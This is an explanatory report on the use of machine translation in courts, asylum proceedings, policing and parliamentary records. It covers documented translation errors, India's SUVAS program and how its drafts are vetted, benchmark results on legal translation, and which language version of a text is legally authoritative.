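In November 2024, Frankie Williams, chief legal officer of the translation company DeepL, told the House of Lords Public Services Committee that often nobody else in court speaks both of the interpreter's languages, so errors go unnoticed, whereas a machine's translation could be checked afterwards (*Interpreting and translation in the Courts Service*, 2024). Later in the session she said that DeepL does not store its translations, and Reggie Mitchell of the speech recognition company Speechmatics said his company deletes its data as standard. To allow such checks, a court would have to keep its own records, including audio of the original answers.

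### Errors in asylum claims

Asylum seekers often have few documents or witnesses, so officials and judges look closely at whether their accounts are consistent. An applicant may describe the same event in an interview, a written statement and a hearing, with a different translator each time. If one translator gets a detail wrong, the applicant seems to have changed the story.

In 2020 Uma Mirkhail, a translator of Afghan languages, was helping a Pashto-speaking refugee whose asylum claim a US court had refused. The woman had said in her interviews that she went through a particular event alone, but her written statement seemed to mention other people. Mirkhail found that an automated tool had changed "I" to "we" in the statement, according to Rest of World's *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (2023). *The Guardian on Respond's language rights interventions*, by Respond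 Crisis Translation, the volunteer group Mirkhail works with, lists this among cases won after the group's translators intervened.

The story rests on the translators' account. The article does not name the court or the tool, so an outsider cannot check whether the judge had other reasons for doubting her. The mistake is plausible, since speech recognition software also confused pronouns in Harrington and colleagues' English recordings.

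Respond describes another case in which a domestic violence survivor reported abuse by "mi jefe". The phrase literally means "my boss", but some Spanish speakers use it to mean "my father". The software translated it as "my boss", so the abuse no longer looked like domestic violence, and the first decision went against the applicant.

Names and dates cause similar trouble. Context, a news site, reported in 2023 that translation apps had turned people's names into months. This could happen in Spanish, where *Abril* is both a name and the word for April. Afghan dates are harder because Afghans have traditionally used a solar calendar whose year starts in March. Adding 621 to the year 1399 gives 2020, but the last month of 1399 fell in February and March 2021. Software that converts only the year would date an attack in that month a year too early, and a police report with the correct date would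 then seem to contradict the applicant.

Context also spoke to a Brazilian who used the name Carlos. He spoke only Portuguese and spent six months in immigration detention in the United States. He filled in his asylum papers by speaking into a tablet with a translation app. Because he could not read, he could not check the Portuguese text or the translation. Samara Zuza, the translator who later helped him, said that the papers named the wrong city and state and reversed sentences. She thinks this is why his first attempts to get released failed, though the article gives no reasons from the authorities.

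Both articles give a figure of 40%, but for different things. In Context, the founder of Respond says one of its translators found problems caused by machine translation in 40% of the Afghan asylum cases he had worked on. In Rest of World, Muhammed Yaseen, also of Respond, expects at least 40% of decisions on Afghan refugees to be wrong if officials rely on machines. Neither figure is a measured error rate, and people with translation problems are more likely than others to seek help from a translators' group.

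Becker (2026), in *Deportation by Language*, argues that governments can break international law by sending people back to danger after inadequate language services. She calls this linguistic refoulement. Refoulement is the forbidden return of refugees to places where they face certain kinds of harm. Her argument covers poor human interpreting as well as software.

### Less common languages and dialects

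The roadside cases all involved Spanish, for which developers have far more training text than for Pashto and Dari, the main languages of Afghanistan. Yaseen told Rest of World in 2023 that the tools he tried could not translate some Dari words for relatives, or military ranks, which matter to former soldiers who fought alongside American troops. When the German embassy to Afghanistan posted a message in Pashto that April, native speakers called it unreadable. The article does not establish whether software wrote it.

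Translation software has improved greatly since then, but a court can learn little about its accuracy in Pashto from average test scores, and automatic scoring is not yet reliable across many languages.

The companies that appeared before the Lords committee gave these figures:

| Company | Languages | Accuracy figure |
|---|---|---|
| DeepL | 33, for text translation | None |
| Speechmatics | 53 for speech recognition, translation in a further 35 | 95% to 98%, for English transcription |
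| LingvoHouse, a translation agency | More than 300, with human linguists | 85% to 90%, for machine translation of standard business documents |

These figures come from the sellers, and none is for a less common language. Even the best figure is weak support for using machine interpreting in court. If transcription errors fell at random, a ten-word answer would be free of errors about 60% of the time at 95% accuracy and about 82% of the time at 98%. Any translation would be made from the transcript, including its errors.

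Williams told the committee that the gap persists because companies have little commercial reason to build software for the languages in which courts are short of interpreters, and little text to train it on. Accents and regional variations add to the difficulty with speech. A committee member cited an academic's account of an AI tool translating a phrase in an Arabic dialect as its exact opposite.

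Mitchell was more optimistic. He said his company had found ways to train on less data, and that Uighurs had supplied a model for their own language to avoid losing it. He expected interpreting software to be usable for about the top 40 languages, particularly in police work but "maybe less so in a verbatim setting in a court".

He also suggested that a system that works in ten tests will probably work very well in the next ninety. Ten tests are far too few for evidence in a criminal trial. A system that fails a quarter of the time would still pass ten independent tests in a row about once in eighteen attempts. Tests on ten clear sentences in a quiet office would also be weak evidence of how well the system works for a frightened witness who speaks a regional dialect.

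### Policy and the shortage of interpreters

US courts have done much of the regulating, case by case. Wolting's department had no policy against using Google Translate. Rest of World reports that the large translation companies that work for US immigration agencies also sell machine translation, and that each agency decides whether to use it. In 2019, ProPublica found that immigration officials were told to use Google Translate to vet applicants' social media accounts.

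In March 2025 President Trump made English the official language of the United States and revoked an order from 2000 that had required federal agencies to plan for people with limited English. The new order left agencies to decide which services to keep offering in other languages. An agency that cuts interpreters to save money now has more reason to use translation software.

British policy on court interpreting was stricter when the committee took evidence. A member quoted a justice minister as saying it was "not appropriate to introduce AI in the courts", while the chair of the Bar Council, which represents barristers, thought AI tools were inevitable in legal work. The Ministry of Justice has since given immigration judges AI transcription for their own notes, which courts do not take as a witness's evidence.

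The committee also asked who would be responsible for a mistake. Williams said DeepL's contracts divide the risk between the company and its customer, and Mitchell suggested insurance. Neither would help a person convicted because of a mistranslation, and Williams acknowledged that an error could cause a miscarriage of justice. Larysa Booth of LingvoHouse wanted a professional interpreter to oversee the software and confirm the result. Lord Laming replied that if a person had to check every statement, the work could go no faster than that person, and he could not see the savings. Mitchell agreed that translation would have to become reliable enough to use without constant checking, and thought testing could achieve this.

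The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that replacing interpreters also displaces human responsibility (Lowy Institute). That is a good objection where an interpreter is available, but often none is. The ACLU of Florida, a civil liberties group, reports that the US government struggles to find interpreters for rare and Indigenous languages, and that asylum seekers feel pressured to interview in a more common language that they speak badly. Asylum applications must be in English, and US law generally gives people only a year after arrival to apply, so a detainee with no translator may have to choose between a bad translation and no application.

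Police often use no translation. NAJIT's *Miranda Warnings Translations*, a guide from the American association of judiciary interpreters and translators, cites a study of 460 court opinions in which 36% of suspects with limited English heard their rights only in English. Human translators also make serious mistakes. An Oklahoma officer who warned a stabbing suspect in Spanish used the word for "treatment" where he meant "statement". The trial judge excluded the suspect's statements, but the state's highest criminal court reversed the decision in 2026, according to the Urbanic Law Firm.

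Software can be a clear improvement on these alternatives. In *State v. Arce* (2025), a driver stopped by police repeatedly held out his phone so that a person on the line could interpret. The officer refused and asked in English, "You're good if we look?" The driver eventually shrugged and said "No problem". The Ohio Court of Appeals upheld the exclusion of the cocaine and $18,000 in cash that the officer found, though one judge thought it a close case. The driver would probably have understood a Spanish sentence from an app more easily than the officer's English.

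But the same officer reached a Spanish interpreter by phone during the stop when she needed to read the driver his rights. Machine translation in a routine stop is therefore more fairly compared with telephone interpreting than with no interpreter. Grosdidier (2019), in *Google Translate Might Not Always be the Best Way*, notes that officers cannot currently expect interpreters on demand, which makes the app a sensible idea. An officer who wants to request a search and cannot make himself understood, though, can also use a consent form in the driver's language, bring a dog or seek a warrant. Someone reporting a crime or asking for a doctor has no such alternatives, and waiting may harm them more than a clumsy translation would.

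## Machine translation of judgments and parliamentary proceedings

A court or parliament that translates its own documents has advantages that an officer at the roadside lacks. The original text survives, a translator can correct the draft before anyone relies on it, and the law usually specifies which language version is authoritative. But people read the translation because they can't read the original, so they can't easily notice a mistake.

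### SUVAS and the Indian courts

India's constitution recognises 22 languages, but much of the country's legal work happens in English, as *From Scratch to Fine-Tuned* (2025), a paper on English–Hindi legal translation, points out. Article 348 requires the Supreme Court and the state high courts to work in English unless the law provides otherwise. In September 2026 the Supreme Court rejected a petition for a panel on making Hindi its official language, according to Deccan Chronicle's *SC Rejects PIL Seeking Panel on Hindi as Apex Court’s Official Language* (2026). The Chief Justice said the court was already publishing short descriptions of its reports in Hindi and regional languages would follow.

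The court's translation program is called SUVAS, short for Supreme Court Vidhik Anuvaad Software (*vidhik anuvaad* means "legal translation"). A government paper, Press Information Bureau's *From Digitisation to Intelligence* (2026), reports that AI tools translate the court's judgments from English into 18 Indian languages. The court publishes the results on a free website. The number of translations has grown quickly:

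- By December 2023 the courts had used AI to translate 31,184 Supreme Court judgments, according to a government answer published by the Lok Sabha (2024), the lower house of India's Parliament.
- By late September 2024 they had published 36,302 Supreme Court judgments in Hindi and 37,661 in other Indian languages, along with about 31,000 high court judgments, according to an answer published by the upper house, the Rajya Sabha (2024).
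- By October 2026 one high court, in Allahabad, had translated 100,000 of its judgments into Hindi, according to LiveLaw's *Allahabad High Court Makes 1 Lakh Judgments Available In Hindi* (2026).

None of these figures measures quality. When the Supreme Court was first testing the software, officials told the news site ThePrint that they wanted at least 90% accuracy. If they meant 90% of words, that target would allow one wrong word in ten. The government's 2026 paper gives no accuracy figure.

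Early reactions were mixed. Slator, which covers the translation industry, reports that the Hindi journalist Om Thanvi complained that terms such as "civil appeal jurisdiction" were mistranslated into Hindi. Slator's writer checked a couple of Kannada translations and found no glaring errors. That sample is too small to show that the Kannada translations were better, but quality could well differ between languages, because some have far more legal text to train on.

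### Who checks the drafts

Judges supervise the translation, but other people read the drafts. A Supreme Court judge heads a committee that monitors the translations and meets regularly with groups of high court judges, according to the Lok Sabha's *Use of AI for Translation of Judicial Proceedings* (2024). The courts say they upload translations only after vetting. In Gujarat, the high court asked practising lawyers to do the vetting in its notice *Requirement for work of Vetting / Validation of Translation* (2025). The lawyers also prepare headnotes, the summaries printed above a judgment, in English and Gujarati.

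In a July notice, the Allahabad High Court (2026) invited retired judicial officers, practising lawyers and law graduates who do not practise to vet "AI generated Hindi translation" of its judgments. Applicants must translate two judgments, one civil and one criminal, as a test. The court pays one rupee, about one US cent, per word of the English judgment.

The test assesses translation, but vetters have to find mistakes in a draft that already reads well. The Italian interns who corrected Whisper's drafts always removed obvious nonsense but seemed to let plausible errors through, and a vetter reading fluent Hindi may miss such errors too. Payment by the word also rewards speed, since a vetter earns 5,000 rupees for a 5,000-word judgment whether they compare every sentence with the English or only skim the Hindi.

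In September 2023 the then Chief Justice wanted about 36,000 judgments in Hindi by 26 November, which would have meant translating 480 a day. If the average judgment had 5,000 words and a vetter could check 1,000 words an hour against the original, that pace would have needed 300 vetters working eight hours every day. The courts had about 36,000 judgments in Hindi by September 2024.

The workload has risen since then. Until recently the Allahabad court translated the judgments its judges had approved for publication in the law reports. Since 17 March 2026 it has also translated every other final judgment of at least three pages, according to LawChakra's *Major Legal Reform*. These ordinary judgments matter most to the people named in them, and other readers who might spot an error probably pay them less attention.

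In June 2026, the Supreme Court of India invited comments on draft national rules for AI in courts. The draft, attached to *Extension of time for submission of views/comments* (2026), permits AI translation of judgments, orders and pleadings "subject to human verification of accuracy and fidelity to the original". But another clause lets the responsible officer skip verification of an AI output if they record their reasons in writing. Staff also need not check each output from administrative tools that court officials have certified as reliable. Translating a finished judgment could arguably count as administrative work, since the judge has already decided the case. The draft does not settle how these exceptions fit with the rule on translation.

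The draft would also let courts treat a harmful mistranslation as an "AI incident", which judges on the court's AI committee would review. The rules were still a draft in late November 2026, according to the Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026).

### "Leave granted"

In a well-known Indian example, Supreme Court Justice K. V. Viswanathan used an AI tool to translate his first judgment at the court into Hindi. The judgment opened with "Leave granted", as many of the court's judgments do. The tool translated this as *chutti swikriti*, which means that time off work has been approved. He described the error in a speech reported in Bar and Bench's *‘Leave granted’ became ‘Chutti swikriti’* (2026).

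He had told the same story in court two years earlier. Dhumale (2024), in *Supreme Court Highlights Errors Of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the Hindi as *chhutti sweekaar* and adds that Justice B. R. Gavai had seen the phrase translated as *avkaash sweekrit*, "vacation approval". The judges' accounts are good evidence that the mistake happened, perhaps more than once. Neither report names the tool, so the error may not have come from SUVAS.

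In law, "leave" means permission. Most people who want to appeal to the Supreme Court must first ask for special leave, which the court can refuse without giving reasons. If the court grants leave, the petition becomes a full appeal and the judges must deliver a reasoned judgment. "Leave granted" therefore means that the court has agreed to hear the appeal.

Software mistranslates "Leave granted" for two reasons. In ordinary English, "leave" in this position usually means time off, and a program trained mostly on ordinary text will favour that meaning. The phrase is also a complete sentence, often the first in the judgment, so a program that translates one sentence at a time has no mention of a court to work from. A program that processes the whole document can use the word "appeal" a line later. Document-level translation should therefore help more here than with a missing pronoun, where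 the answer may not be in the text.

Translating the Hindi back into English would probably not reveal the error, although the same check would have exposed *buscar* in the Kansas case. *Chutti swikriti* would come back as something like "leave approved", which an English-speaking judge might accept as correct.

A Hindi-speaking vetter would easily notice if "leave" in the first line of a judgment were translated as "holiday". Other legal terms with everyday meanings are more dangerous because the wrong translation can still make sense. A "prayer" is the request at the end of a petition, and "consideration" in a contract is what each side gives in exchange. If a buyer signed "without consideration", the buyer gave nothing in exchange, but a Hindi version saying that the buyer signed without thinking would also make sense.

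### Test results on legal text

Researchers have started to count such errors. *Towards English* (2026) tests translation from English into Mizo, a language spoken mainly in the north-eastern Indian state of Mizoram. The researchers adapted NLLB, a Meta model built to cover about 200 languages, to legal text and compared its output with a human translation. They sorted the test passages by the kind of language used in them.

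| Passages with | BLEU score |
|---|---|
| Abbreviations | 34.05 |
| Names of statutes | 32.18 |
| Legal terms | 19.71 |

BLEU, the word-overlap score, is higher here when the system can copy text directly from the English. Legal terms score low because the system has difficulty with them. In 50 of 230 passages containing legal terms (21.7%), it kept an English word, such as "evidence" or "learned" (as in "learned judge"), where the translator had used a Mizo one. In another 19 (8.3%), it did the opposite, replacing a word such as "affidavit" that the translator had kept in English. In seven (3%), it used a different but acceptable Mizo word, which would still lower the BLEU score.

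An English word left in a Mizo sentence is an obstacle for litigants, but they can see it and ask a lawyer to explain it. They have no reason to ask about a Mizo word that looks right but has the wrong legal meaning. An error rate that combines the two kinds of error would hide this difference.

Words of duty and permission are harder still, because English uses "may" for both permission ("the tenant may sublet") and possibility ("the roof may leak"). *PolicyKG* (2026) tested a language model on sorting the rules in institutional policies into duties, permissions and other categories. The model was right 86.9% of the time overall, but classified 22 of 75 permissions as duties. The test was entirely in English, so it doesn't give an error rate for translation, but it suggests that a model can misread "may" before translating anything.

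A small error in the target language can change the legal meaning. In the Hindi of Indian statutes, "the court shall hear" typically ends in *karega* and "the court may hear" in *kar sakega*. If the software drops *sak*, the court's choice becomes an obligation. Dropping a "not" does similar damage, for instance in a bail order that says a man must not leave the district.

Swiss law allows a larger test because the country publishes federal legislation in German, French and Italian, and all three versions are equally binding. *SwiLTra-Bench* (2025) assembled more than 180,000 matching passages from Swiss laws, headnotes and press releases. The strongest general-purpose language models did best overall. Systems built specifically for translation did well on statutes, whose wording is repetitive, but worse on headnotes. Smaller open models improved after training on legal text but still performed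 worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the leading models.

The guidelines for scoring the Swiss translations require accuracy, fidelity to Swiss legal usage and consistent terms. A perfect translation gets 1.0, and one with major errors that affect the legal meaning gets 0.1 to 0.3. These grades are more informative than word overlap, but averaging them can hide a serious error, as word error rate does. If 99 passages in a judgment are perfect and the passage that states the criminal sentence scores 0.1, the average is 0.991. The guidelines also use the professional translation as the standard, so the test shows how close a system comes to a human translator but can't easily show that it has done better.

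*TransLaw* (2025), a study of Hong Kong case law, calls the Swiss results unsatisfactory, citing wrong legal words, invented terms and misinterpreted complex terminology. Both descriptions can be fair, since the best system in a comparison may still not be good enough for a court. Current models are much stronger than those of early 2025 and probably make fewer obvious mistakes, but neither study tested them.

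Developers are trying to fix the terminology directly. *TransLaw* combines several language-model agents with a Hong Kong legal glossary and rounds of feedback, and professional translators score the results. *Solving the Unsolvable* (2025) describes a related project that switched from a conventional translation engine to large language models in October 2023. People correct the models' draft translations of Hong Kong judgments, and the corrections feed back into the system. A glossary would permanently fix the translation of "leave granted" but would help less with "may", which has no single correct translation.

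### Which version counts in India

Indian courts limit the harm from translation errors by giving the translations no legal force. When the Delhi High Court began publishing SUVAS translations in Hindi, each carried a disclaimer, quoted by Bar and Bench, that the litigant may use the text only to understand the judgment and that, for every official purpose, "the English version of the judgment shall be authentic". A Gujarati version of a 2006 Supreme Court of India judgment carries the same disclaimer in Gujarati and English.

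The disclaimer prevents translation errors from changing the court's decision, but it does much less to protect a litigant who acts on the translation. If a judgment gives a tenant three months to leave and the Hindi version says three years, the landlord can enforce the English text, and the tenant can lawfully use the Hindi version only to explain her mistake. She could ask a lawyer to check the English, but people who can easily do that have less need of the translation.

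Translation into English carries more risk because judges rely on the result. When a case reaches the Supreme Court from a lower court, documents in local languages need English versions, as Slator explains. In October 2025 the court criticised a poor English translation of a civil court's judgment, according to LiveLaw's *Supreme Court Deplores Poor English Translation Of Trial Court Judgment* (2025). The report does not attribute the translation to AI. But an appeal judge who doesn't read the original language depends on the translation, as the Hindi-speaking litigant does, and the judge's misunderstanding can decide the case.

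### Parliaments with several languages

Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms makes the English and French versions of Parliament's statutes, records and journals equally authoritative. The Official Languages Act requires the report of debates to include each speech in the language the member used, with a translation into the other. Labels mark the translated passages, so a reader who doubts a phrase can find the words actually spoken.

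Human translators have long translated Canada's parliamentary debates between English and French. Around 1990, IBM researchers trained early statistical systems on these translations, which helped create modern machine translation. If Parliament's translators now start from machine drafts, any mistake left in a published statute could matter in court, because judges compare the English and French versions and look for a meaning that fits both.

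The European Parliament's verbatim report of its debates prints each speech in the original language. Until the early 2010s, the Parliament also translated the full report into the other official languages, which is where the Europarl collection came from. It then stopped, largely to save money. Someone who wants to read a Finnish member's speech in Portuguese now depends mostly on machine translation, and has no official Portuguese text to compare it with. By contrast, all language versions of EU legislation are equally authentic, so human translators and lawyers check them before adoption.

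In the early 2010s the Welsh Senedd adopted machine translation, corrected by people, to produce a fully bilingual record of its full sittings at a lower cost. Its committee transcripts instead report each speaker in the original language, with a transcription of the live English interpretation beside any Welsh. Anyone reading a Welsh contribution in English is therefore reading words an interpreter chose in seconds. Acts of the Senedd have equal standing in both languages.

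India's Parliament works mainly in Hindi and English, although a member who can't speak either well may get permission to use another language. In March 2025 the Lok Sabha's secretariat and the IT ministry agreed to develop AI translation for parliamentary documents and debates, under the name Sansad Bhashini. The constitution makes the English text authoritative for central legislation and in the courts.

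| Record | How the translation is made | Version that counts |
|---|---|---|
| Indian Supreme Court judgments | AI draft, then vetting | English |
| Canadian debates | Human translators | Each speech as spoken; both versions of statutes |
| European Parliament debates | No full official translation | Each speech as spoken; all versions of legislation |
| Senedd full sittings | Machine draft corrected by people | Both versions of Acts |

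An error in a translated debate usually does less damage than one in a judgment, since a debate doesn't order anyone to do anything. But it can still attribute a promise to a minister who didn't make it. A reader can correct the error from the original only if the record of the debate shows which language each person spoke, as Canada's does.

### Court forms and orders in the United States

American state courts translate forms for people who speak little English, and commonly treat the translation as a guide. In California, for example, translated domestic violence forms carry a notice that they are for information only, and people must file the English version. A wrong word in the Spanish instructions can lead someone to give a wrong answer on the English form, and the judge will see that answer without the instructions that caused it.

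Rules on human review differ between courts and agencies. An unusually specific 2024 federal regulation for health programmes requires a qualified human translator to review machine translation when the text is critical to a person's rights or benefits, when accuracy is essential, or when the source is complex or technical. Most court orders would meet at least one of those tests, but the regulation doesn't apply to courts, which set their own policies.

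Machine translation with careful review is well suited to forms. A court translates a blank form once and may use it thousands of times, so it can justify paying for two reviewers and a test with people who will fill it in. Orders are harder to translate because the judge writes part of each one for one person, often on the day it takes effect. The printed section of a protective order might have an excellent Spanish translation while the lines the judge adds, such as when and where a father may collect his children, have none.

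A court short of time may use an app to translate the conditions in an order. It could reduce the risk of error by giving judges a list of standard conditions that translators have already checked, with only names, dates and places to fill in. If an order includes anything outside the list, a staff interpreter could read it aloud to both parties before they leave, while the judge is still there to correct it.
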